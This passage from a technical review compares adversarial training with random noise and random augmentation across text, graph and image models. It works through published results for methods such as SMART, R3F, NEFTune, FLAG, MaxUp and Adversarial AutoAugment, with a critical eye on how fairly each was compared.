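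SMART also has a second penalty, which discourages the model's predictions on clean text from moving far from those of a running average of its earlier weights. This has nothing to do with adversarial examples, so it matters how much each penalty contributes. Jiang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using BERT-base:

| Task | Ordinary | SMART | Without the smoothness penalty | Without the running-average penalty |
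|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. On MNLI, most of the gain depends on the smoothness penalty. On RTE, where the improvement looks most impressive, the model gets 7.3 of the 7.7 points without adversarial perturbation. The remaining 0.4 points correspond to about one validation example. Either penalty alone is enough on RTE, presumably because ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 examples is so unstable that many kinds of regularization would help.

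With RoBERTa-large, SMART raised validation accuracy from 90.2 to 91.1 per cent on MNLI and from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent on RTE. It beat FreeLB's published scores on six of eight tasks. FreeLB was ahead on CoLA and on QQP, a test of detecting duplicate questions. The SMART paper includes no version of the method with random noise.

*Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, by Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), has the same gap. With BERT-base, it reports average GLUE validation scores of 81.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 83.5 for FreeLB, 83.7 for VAT and 84.2 for its own method, which directs each attack towards one of the wrong labels that the model most often confuses with the right one. The choice of attack therefore matters a little, but these results can't show whether an attack was necessary.

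### Random noise in place of the gradient search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, tested this directly by removing the attack from SMART. Their method, R3F, uses the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x),\,p(x+z)\big)$$

where z is Gaussian or uniform random noise. R3F stands in roughly the same relation to SMART as random perturbation training does to VAT. It also drops SMART's running-average penalty, so more than the direction of the noise changes. A variant called R4F adds a limit on how sharply the final classification layer can respond to its input.

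R3F needs two forward passes and one backward pass per update. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an R3F update takes as much as 4 forward passes, compared with 3 for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART and FreeLB take as much as 6 with one gradient step and 12 with three.

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten random seeds per task. Their baseline followed recent advice to train for longer and to correct a known flaw in the optimiser. Apart from the FreeLB figures, which are medians of five runs from its own paper, and SMART's published scores, the results in this table are theirs:

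| Task | Improved ordinary, median | R3F, median | R3F, best run | FreeLB, median | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

The paper's main comparison sets the best of R3F's ten runs against the median of FreeLB's five, which favours R3F. On CoLA, R3F leads by 0.1 in this comparison but trails by 0.5 when both scores are medians. On QQP, FreeLB's median (92.6) is higher than R3F's best run (92.4). R3F's median on SST-2 is also lower than that of the improved ordinary baseline, although the paper describes its methods as better than ordinary fine-tuning on every task.

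R3F and FreeLB nearly tie on median scores. In the table, R3F leads on MNLI and RTE and FreeLB leads on MRPC, CoLA and SST-2, but the differences on RTE and MRPC are about one validation example each. SMART's 92.0 on RTE beats R3F by about ten examples, while R3F beats SMART by a similar number on MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART themselves with ten seeds, and R3F had the higher median and the higher best score on the three tasks they plot. So random noise gives most or all of the benefit of adversarial training with at most two-thirds of the computation of the least demanding adversarial method.

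This contradicts the 2016 results on IMDB, where random noise did clearly worse. One possible reason is that the noise in R3F is too small to matter. Its standard deviation is 0.00001, and a 100-token sentence in RoBERTa-large has 102,400 embedding entries, so the whole perturbation has a length of about 0.003. According to the Taylor expansion, the penalty from random noise shrinks with the square of the noise's size, so it should be negligible here.

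But the model also uses dropout at a rate of 0.1. If the two forward passes switch off different units, their predictions will differ even without noise, and the penalty will mostly reduce the model's sensitivity to dropout. SMART's ε is just as small, so its penalty may also mostly reduce sensitivity to dropout rather than to the adversarial perturbation. This would explain why removing the gradient search hurt performance so little. A run with the penalty and no noise would settle this, but neither paper reports one.

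Because R3F needs little computation, Aghajanyan and colleagues could apply it to writing summaries, which takes much more computation than classification. Scores for overlap with human summaries rose from 39.3 to 40.5 on news headlines and from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts. They did not test any adversarial method on summaries.

XNLI tests a model on 15 languages after fine-tuning in English. Accuracy on the English questions was 89.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 89.4 with R3F, 89.6 with R4F and 89.3 with the targeted attacks of Pereira and colleagues. Averaged over all the languages, accuracy was 81.7 per cent with the targeted attacks, 81.4 with R4F and 81.2 with R3F. Pereira and colleagues copied the R3F and R4F figures from the earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could explain gaps of this size.

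R3F did less well when another team tested it. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, fine-tuned BERT-large on 13 tasks, with at most 10,000 training examples for seven of the larger ones. They averaged five successful runs per task and left out runs that failed to learn. R3F beat ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks, lost on five and tied on two.

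Razdaibiedina and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings and training on the usual labels. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on nine of the 13 tasks and R3F on 11. The average score across the seven GLUE tasks was 77.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, 77.3 for R3F and 78.4 for Gaussian noise. They left out FreeLB and SMART because R3F had already outperformed them in the earlier paper. That is unfortunate, since the earlier comparison was close and their own results for R3F were mixed.

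### Random noise in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing a text. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this stage. They draw each entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiply the whole vector by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

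where L is the number of tokens and d is the number of entries per token. The typical length of the noise is then α/√3 for any length of text. The team took this scaling from work on adversarial training. They tried α = 5, 10 and 15, and the extra computation is negligible.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's replies to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003. The score is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the results were:

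| Instruction dataset | Ordinary (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 |

The 70-billion-parameter version improved from 75.0 to 88.8 per cent on Evol-Instruct. The gains were smaller when the team trained only small add-on matrices on a compressed model. A 30-billion-parameter model trained that way improved by at most two points.

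NEFTune's noise made no visible difference on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and ARC, so it does not improve clean accuracy as usually defined. It did increase a judge's preference for the model's replies.

That preference may partly reflect length. After training on Alpaca, the average reply grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and both people and GPT-4 tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested this by making ordinary models write more, using the first version of LLaMA:

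| Model trained on Alpaca | Win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4 | 375 |
| Ordinary, forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.6 | 1,111 |
| Ordinary, asked for a long and comprehensive reply | 48.0 | 621 |
| With noise | 62.0 | 1,058 |

Forcing the model to keep writing made its replies as long as NEFTune's but brought little benefit. Asking for a long and comprehensive reply gave more than half of NEFTune's gain, even though the replies were much shorter than NEFTune's. Gaussian noise made replies even longer than NEFTune's without raising the win rate. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but a tendency to give fuller answers could explain much of it.

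The size of the gain also depends on the judge. The improvement on Alpaca was 35 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but 14 with ChatGPT. When members of the team compared 140 pairs of replies without knowing which model produced them, they preferred the noisy model in 88 cases and the ordinary one in 30, with 22 draws. GPT-4's ratings favoured the noisy model even more strongly. The team also chose α for each dataset using AlpacaEval scores, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic.

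One experiment directly compares random noise with adversarial noise. On Evol-Instruct, with ChatGPT as the judge, the first LLaMA model scored 62.3 per cent with ordinary training, 63.5 with adversarial noise from FreeLB after tuning, and 67.5 with random noise from NEFTune. Random noise scored four points higher than adversarial noise, a difference of about 32 prompts. This is decent evidence that this kind of improvement doesn't need a gradient search, but the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

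Jain and colleagues think the noise keeps the model from copying the style and wording of a small instruction dataset. Consistent with this, the model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction set, and its replies to training prompts shared fewer phrases with the dataset's answers. The models tested were from 2022 and 2023. Models in 2026 are much stronger and trained more elaborately, so the noise may help them less or not at all.

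### Graph networks

A graph network makes predictions about connected things, such as products that people buy together or atoms in a molecule. Each item is a node with a list of features, and each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. Crops and flips have no obvious equivalent for graphs, so random augmentation usually means dropping or sampling connections.

*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) perturbs the node features and leaves the connections unchanged. Its method, FLAG, is similar to FreeLB. It starts from uniform random noise, takes three gradient-sign steps and averages the weight gradients from the three perturbed versions. It has no projection, so the step size and the number of steps limit the size of the perturbation. When only some nodes have labels, FLAG can perturb the unlabelled ones more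 strongly, on the reasoning that distant neighbours should have less influence on a prediction.

The team tested FLAG on the Open Graph Benchmark, mostly with ten runs per result. These are some of the gains and losses in test scores:

| Task | Network | Ordinary | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories, accuracy | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 |
| Product categories, accuracy | GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.36 |
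| Topics of scientific papers, accuracy | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 |
| Drug interactions, top-20 hit rate | GCN | 37.07 | 51.41 |
| Protein functions, ROC-AUC | GraphSAGE | 77.68 | 76.57 |
| Protein functions, ROC-AUC | DeeperGCN | 85.80 | 85.96 |

ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Most results improved, usually by less than a point. The gain on drug interactions is large even compared with that task's variation of about five points between runs. The protein dataset has no node features, so researchers construct them from the connections, and FLAG lowered the scores of the two networks that used averages as features. It also lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on the product data by 0.4 points with one way of splitting the graph into batches.

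FLAG did better than stronger attacks. When GAT was used to predict product categories, eight-step PGD reached 80.96 per cent accuracy. A version that updates the weights after every attack step reached 79.42 per cent, no better than ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues had criticised that version for using outdated gradients. Kong and colleagues attribute FLAG's advantage to its mixture of perturbation sizes.

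FLAG kept part of its gain when it made fewer passes through the data to roughly match the time of ordinary training. It took 91 minutes, compared with 88, and reached 80.64 per cent accuracy, a gain of 1.2 points. AdvProp lost accuracy on ImageNet under the same condition. Separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed data, which mattered a lot for ResNets, added less than 0.1 points here.

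Random regularisation still helped more than adversarial training. Dropout raised GAT's accuracy at predicting product categories by 3.8 points, and adding FLAG raised it by another 2.3. One of FLAG's three perturbations is random noise, and the main experiments include no run with random feature noise alone, so it is unclear how much of FLAG's benefit depends on the gradient.

### Why text loses less clean accuracy than images

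Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy on images by ten points or more, but on text and graphs it usually raises accuracy slightly. Kong and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the type of input rather than the type of network. Words and many node features are discrete, while pixel values in photographs vary almost continuously.

They give three pieces of evidence. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a plain network with no graph structure from 61.1 to 62.4 per cent on the product data, although it tends to lower the accuracy of such networks on images. It can also raise clean accuracy on MNIST, where the pixels are nearly black and white. They also added Gaussian noise to the discrete features of Cora, a small network of scientific papers, to make the features continuous. FGSM training helped a graph network on the original data but began to hurt as the noise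 grew.

The Cora experiment is the most direct test, but the added noise also blurs the information in the features. The noise may itself act as a regulariser, which would reduce the benefit of FGSM. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of making the inputs continuous from the effect of making them noisier. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to support the idea.

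Discreteness might help because the space around each word is empty, so a small step doesn't reach another word. Jain and colleagues added noise to 5,200 Alpaca examples and found that the nearest word to each noisy embedding was still the original at every strength they used for training, which supports this explanation. But Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes are also much further apart than the usual ε, so empty space between examples can't be the whole explanation.

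The size of the perturbation is probably more important. The large accuracy losses on images come from choosing ε to match an attacker. Text has no natural limit for an attacker, so researchers choose the ε that gives the best validation score. Tsipras and colleagues lost less than half a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small enough L2 limit. If researchers also tuned ε for clean accuracy on images, much of the contrast between the two fields might disappear.

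Training on clean examples alongside adversarial ones doesn't explain the contrast. SMART and VAT keep the loss on clean examples, but FreeLB and FLAG train only on perturbed inputs and still improve on ordinary training.

Another likely factor is overfitting. Fine-tuning adjusts hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples, so a regulariser has a lot to correct. In the BERT-base results of Jiang and colleagues, SMART's gains were largest on the smallest datasets:

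| Task | Training examples | Gain from SMART (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 7.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 3.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 4.4 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.1 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 0.6 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 0.6 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 1.1 |

The tasks differ in many ways besides size, and the adversarial part added little on RTE. Still, the pattern is consistent with the image results, where adversarial perturbations helped most when labels were scarce.

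Zhu and colleagues attribute FreeLB's gains to smoothness, meaning that small changes to the embeddings alter the loss less. They measured the largest increase in loss near each validation example, and FreeLB had the smallest increase on all three tasks they tested. However, smoother models were not always more accurate. On MRPC, the ordinary model they measured was the least smooth of the three but the most accurate, at 91.7 per cent compared with 91.2 for both PGD and FreeLB. On CoLA, the increase in loss for the PGD model was more than 20 times that for the ordinary model, but the PGD model scored higher.

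Text models can also adapt their own embeddings, as the separation of "good" and "bad" on IMDB illustrates, whereas an image network can't change its pixels. Jain and colleagues tested whether the benefit of random noise depends on this by freezing the embeddings during instruction tuning. The win rate with noise was 61.1 per cent with frozen embeddings and 62.6 with trainable ones, compared with 48.3 for ordinary training. Almost all of the benefit of random noise therefore comes from the rest of the network. Nobody in these studies froze the embeddings during adversarial training, but the changes to "good" and "bad" suggest that adapting them might matter more there.

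## Choosing realistic transformations adversarially instead of at random

FGSM and PGD can change every pixel separately, and the patterns they produce hardly ever occur in real photographs. A search could instead cover changes that do occur, such as a new angle, a thicker pen stroke or a tighter crop, and use the classifier to find the ones it handles worst. Random augmentation already makes many of these changes, so the comparison is between choosing them adversarially or at random.

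### Searching the latent space of a generative model

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, assume that real images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. They measured how far PGD examples lie from this manifold. On images whose manifold they knew exactly, the point on the manifold nearest to a PGD example was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the surface. They argue that this is natural for a well-trained classifier, because its loss is low and almost constant along the manifold, so the gradient points away from it.

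To stay on the manifold, they search with a generative model. An encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and a decoder, dec, turns a code back into an image. A small change to the code alters something like the slant or boldness of a digit. The search looks for the change ζ that raises the classifier's loss most:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\ y\big)$$

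The search works much like PGD. Each step decodes z + ζ, computes the loss on the resulting image, and backpropagates through the classifier and decoder to update ζ. Stutz and colleagues used 40 steps and limited each entry of ζ to 0.3. One search removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar from a picture of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues regard robustness to these images as "essentially generalization". An image on the manifold could appear in a test set, so misclassifying it is a test error. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell, while the success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed. On-manifold robustness still differs from test accuracy, because test error counts each kind of image as often as it occurs, whereas the attack searches for the worst variant near each image, however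 rare.

They tested on-manifold adversarial training on four datasets. They made one of them, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, so they had a perfect decoder for it. The others were EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female). For these they had to train a generative model for each class.

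The paper reports test errors only in plots. On FONTS, on-manifold training clearly lowered test error, especially with few training images, and a learned decoder worked about as well as the perfect one. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generated images were less realistic. Image generators have improved much since 2018, so this limit probably matters less now. A modern test would need a control trained on the same number of images drawn at random from the same generator.

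Stutz and colleagues also replaced the generative model with six numbers that set the image's shift, shear, scale and rotation. Choosing these numbers adversarially restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and worked better than choosing them at random. Random changes to the latent code did not help much either. These direct controls favour the adversarial choice, but the images were small, the main networks had only three or four convolutional layers, and the search needed up to 40 gradient steps per image. With the same computation, the random method could have trained on many more transformed images.

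### Training on the hardest of several random copies

*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) dropped the gradient search. Its algorithm uses any existing augmentation to make m random copies of each training image, runs all of them through the network, and updates the weights using only the copy with the highest loss. It therefore works with crops, cut-outs and other operations that have no useful gradient.

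Suppose the network processes four random crops of a cat photograph, and its margins on them are 3, 2, 1 and −1. The table shows the logistic loss on each crop and the crop's influence on the update, which shrinks as the margin grows.

| Margin | Loss | Influence when averaging over four | Influence with worst-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0 |
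| −1 | 1.31 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Averaging already gives the hardest crop 63 per cent of the total influence, because the network has little left to learn from the easy ones. Worst-of-four gives it all of the influence and makes the total 2.5 times as large. This is useful if the hardest crop shows the cat from an awkward angle, but if the crop has missed the cat, worst-of-four pushes the network four times as strongly as averaging does towards calling a sofa a cat.

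Picking the worst copy also changes the penalty that random noise adds to the loss, because the maximum keeps the linear term of the Taylor expansion, which averaging cancels. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, Gong and colleagues prove that MaxUp adds a multiple of s‖g‖₂, where g is the input gradient, and that the multiple grows like √(log m) for m copies. The multiple is about 1.03 for four copies, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. MaxUp is a very mild attack, since an adversarial step as long as the noise would have a multiple of √n for an input with n values, or about 55 on a CIFAR-10 image.

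Gong and colleagues compared MaxUp with the same augmentation applied once at random. They used Cutout on the CIFAR datasets and CutMix on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | One random copy (%) | MaxUp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.84 | 95.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.92 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 73.64 | 75.26 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.59 | 82.48 |
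| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 79.83 | 80.26 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 85.22 | 85.45 |

The CIFAR gains are larger than the variation between runs. The ImageNet experiments used MaxUp only to fine-tune networks that were already trained, so some of the gain may come from the extra epochs. MaxUp also helped two recurrent language models, using only two copies of each example with words deleted at random. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, it lowered perplexity from 55.01 to 54.27. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

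The best number of copies depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 did best with four copies and was almost a point less accurate with twenty, while the much wider WideResNet-28-10 did best with ten. The main results use these best settings, which the paper compares on test images, so the results probably overstate accuracy a little.

No run averages over m copies, so the gain from picking the hardest copy can't be separated from the gain from having several copies. Gong and colleagues describe the extra computation, m forward passes per update, as insignificant. But if a backward pass counts as two forward passes, an update takes 2.3 times as much computation with four copies and 4.3 times as much with ten. Averaging would take even more, because it needs a backward pass for every copy.

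### Learning a policy that raises the loss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, did include the control with several random copies. Their method trains a second, small network, the controller, to propose difficult augmentation policies. A policy consists of five pairs of operations, such as a rotation followed by a change in contrast, each with its own strength. Training goes as follows:

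1. At the start of an epoch, the controller draws eight policies at random from its current probabilities.
2. The training loop makes eight copies of every batch, augments each copy with a different policy, and trains the classifier on all eight.
3. At the end of the epoch, the controller receives the average loss under each policy as a reward, and makes the policies with high losses more likely.

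Step 3 uses reinforcement learning because the classifier's gradient can't pass back through operations like reducing the number of colours. The table shows ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet as the team added one component at a time.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One copy, crops and flips | 76.31 |
| Eight copies, crops and flips | 77.30 |
| Eight copies, random policies | 78.32 |
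| Eight copies, adversarial policies | 79.40 |

The adversarial choice added 1.08 points, or 540 images out of 50,000, to the accuracy from random policies. This is the best evidence for choosing realistic transformations adversarially, because the last two rows need almost the same computation. Random policies and the extra copies each added about as much, though the first row also used a different learning-rate schedule. All three eight-copy runs need a lot of computation. Training took 1,280 GPU-hours, compared with 160 for a network that uses a finished AutoAugment policy, though AutoAugment's search took another 15,000.

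### Simple random policies

The result looks less secure next to Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*. For each image, TrivialAugment draws one operation from a list of 14 and a strength from 31 levels, all with equal probability, and applies it. It has nothing to tune. Müller and Hutter tested it with eight copies per batch, following the set-up of Adversarial AutoAugment closely:

| Dataset and network | Adversarial AutoAugment (%) | TrivialAugment (%) |
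|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 98.10 | 98.04 |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.15 | 98.12 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.51 | 84.62 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.90 | 86.02 |

None of these differences is larger than the uncertainty in the averages. On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment improved from 97.46 to 98.04 per cent when the WideResNet trained on eight copies instead of one. Most of Adversarial AutoAugment's lead over AutoAugment (97.3 per cent with one copy) therefore seems to come from the copies. TrivialAugment also allows stronger distortions, such as rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of the usual 30. The random policies of Zhang and colleagues may have been too mild to be the best random baseline. Müller and Hutter did not run the eight-copy test on ImageNet, so the 1.08-point gain there still stands.

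Random policies also match those found by non-adversarial search. On WideResNet-28-10, Cubuk and colleagues found RandAugment 0.1 points less accurate than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. Even RandAugment's two settings may not need tuning. Müller and Hutter tried all 90 combinations of them on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, and the best reached 96.42 per cent accuracy. TrivialAugment, which needs no such search, averaged 96.62 per cent over ten runs.

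Searches with opposite goals have worked about equally well. Fast AutoAugment looks for transformations that a trained network still classifies correctly, whereas Adversarial AutoAugment rewards those that the network gets wrong. Fast AutoAugment performs about as well as AutoAugment. When Cubuk and colleagues adjusted RandAugment's probabilities to favour transformations that left held-out images easy to classify, accuracy rose from 86.8 to 87.4 per cent with 4,000 training images from CIFAR-10. If favouring easy transformations can help too, difficulty is probably not the main reason these methods work. They all show the network a wide variety of images, which may matter more.

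Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. They point out that putting all the probability on the single hardest policy exactly solves Adversarial AutoAugment's stated objective. So after every epoch, they measured the loss of every policy on the whole training set and used the policy with the highest loss for the next epoch. This is far too slow for practical use, but it removes the controller's randomness.

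With one augmented copy per image, the hardest policy lowered WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 points compared with Cutout alone, while random policies raised it by 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the hardest policy lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and random policies raised it by 1.3. The exact search chose the two highest strengths 77 per cent of the time, and three operations (rotation, colour inversion and brightness) made up more than half of its choices. Adversarial AutoAugment used the highest strengths less than 30 per cent of the time and chose its operations almost evenly. Blaas and colleagues conclude that Adversarial AutoAugment's success comes from randomness and a mild shift towards harder images, not from solving the adversarial problem.

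However, using one policy for a whole epoch makes the images much less varied as well as harder, so the experiment doesn't show that hard images are harmful when they are also diverse.

### Random operations with an adversarial mixture

In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to make augmented images both difficult and varied. They started from AugMix, which sends an image through three chains of random operations, blends the results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original image. AugMax still draws the operations and their strengths at random, but chooses the blending weights by gradient ascent on the loss. This is possible because blending, unlike many of the operations, has a usable gradient. The search takes at most five steps on ImageNet and ten on smaller datasets, and stops once the network misclassifies the image.

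| Dataset and network | Ordinary training (%) | AugMix (%) | AugMax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.56 | 95.79 | 95.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-29 | 95.60 | 96.25 | 96.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.99 | 78.23 | 78.69 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 76.19 | 77.03 | 76.80 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-29 | 79.95 | 78.58 | 80.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.64 | 61.79 | 62.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.83 | 68.06 | 67.62 |

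On clean images, the adversarial mixture makes little consistent difference to accuracy. The one large gain over AugMix, 2.12 points for ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100, comes where AugMix had done worse than ordinary training. On ImageNet, both methods lowered clean accuracy, and AugMax lowered it more. The AugMax networks also used different normalisation layers than the AugMix networks, with separate batch statistics for clean and augmented images, so even the gains may not come from the adversarial search. AugMax is mainly meant to improve accuracy on corrupted images, where its advantage is clearer. An ImageNet epoch took about 1.5 times as long with AugMax as with AugMix.

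Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the search controls more of the augmentation. These are results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Strengths of the operations | Blending weights | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 78.23 |
| Random | Adversarial | 78.52 |
| Adversarial | Random | 72.36 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 56.61 |

The team chose the strengths adversarially by drawing five random sets and keeping the one with the highest loss. They also added a separate attack that warps the image, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, a drop of almost six points is a strong warning against letting the search pick angles and shifts.

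### When the hardest transformation destroys the label

A high loss alone doesn't show whether a transformation has exposed a weakness in the network or made the object unrecognisable. In a photo of a cat, for example, a crop that leaves out the cat will usually have a higher loss than any crop that shows it, so a search for the highest loss will tend to select a crop without the cat.

Training on the worst of several random transformations can make rare damage to images common. Suppose a random crop misses the object 5 per cent of the time, and such a crop always has the highest loss. Training on one random crop then uses a mislabelled image in 5 per cent of updates. Training on the worst of four uses one whenever any of the four misses the object, which happens 19 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 40 per cent with ten crops and 64 per cent with twenty. This may be one reason why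 MaxUp did worse with twenty copies than with four on the smaller network.

Stutz and colleagues count an altered image as an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. They argue that the attack in the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this definition. In the version with 10,000 weak features, a typical attacked example has a first feature that favours the original label by 19 to 1, but its weak features together favour the other label by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, to 1. The attack has in effect turned it into an example of the other class. The trade-off in that problem may therefore have little bearing on attacks that leave an object recognisable.

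In practice, they try to preserve the label by using a separate generative model for each class. When they trained one model on all the classes together, the search drifted from one class into another, even with the limit on ζ cut from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on the resulting examples gave slightly lower test accuracy than ordinary training. A model trained only on fives is less likely to change the label, although it can still produce a five that looks more like a six.

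The other methods limit the adversarial search. Adversarial AutoAugment keeps its operations within a moderate range of strengths and slightly penalizes the controller for settling on a few policies. MaxUp compares only a few random copies of each image. AugMax picks the operations and their strengths at random and stops searching at the model's first mistake. When Wang and colleagues let the search continue until the second or third mistake, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.68 per cent to 95.60 and 95.51 per cent respectively.

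How strong the transformations can be depends on the data. Müller and Hutter found that applying every operation at full strength gave the best results on house numbers, at 98.16 per cent compared with 98.05 for random strengths. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy from 83.54 to 82.98 per cent. They suggest that a house number usually remains readable after a drastic change of colour. Someone has to use this kind of knowledge to choose the operations and their limits, whether transformations are then selected within those limits randomly or adversarially.

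Mild changes also seem worth keeping in the mixture. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* measures how close augmented CIFAR-100 images are to their originals. AugMix produces many close copies and RandAugment a few. StyleAug and DeepAug produce almost none, and both badly reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR images. Always picking the hardest copy removes the mild ones. Blaas and colleagues got their best adversarial result on CIFAR-10 with a schedule that introduced hard policies in the middle of training and returned to the easiest ones for the last 50 of 200 epochs. With two copies per image, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for random policies. On CIFAR-100, random policies still did better, gaining 1.8 points compared with 1.2.

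## Tests on shifted data and new tasks

Most of the test images so far came from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier may also meet fog, a noisy sensor or a style of picture that its training set lacks. A systematic difference like this between training and test data is called distribution shift. Training on worst-case changes might prepare a model for these shifts, even though nobody designs them to fool it. AdvProp's largest gains on ImageNet were on shifted test sets, but there was no random control. Training on random noise or random augmentation might prepare a model just as well.

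### How corruption benchmarks score a model

The corruption benchmark ImageNet-C comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

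Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at strength s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(s,c)}$$

The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9 per cent, which is 55 per cent of AlexNet's 43.5. Its score on corrupted images is 76.7 per cent, so corruption removes about half of its lead over AlexNet.

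Low clean accuracy worsens a model's score, even if corruption adds few errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure, ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet.

The rules discourage training on any of the 15 corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise breaks this rule for one corruption and nearly breaks it for shot and impulse noise. An average over all 15 therefore overstates how well any method that trains on noise, whether random or adversarial, prepares a model for changes it has not seen. The other 12 corruptions are a better test of this.

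### Adversarial examples and errors in random noise

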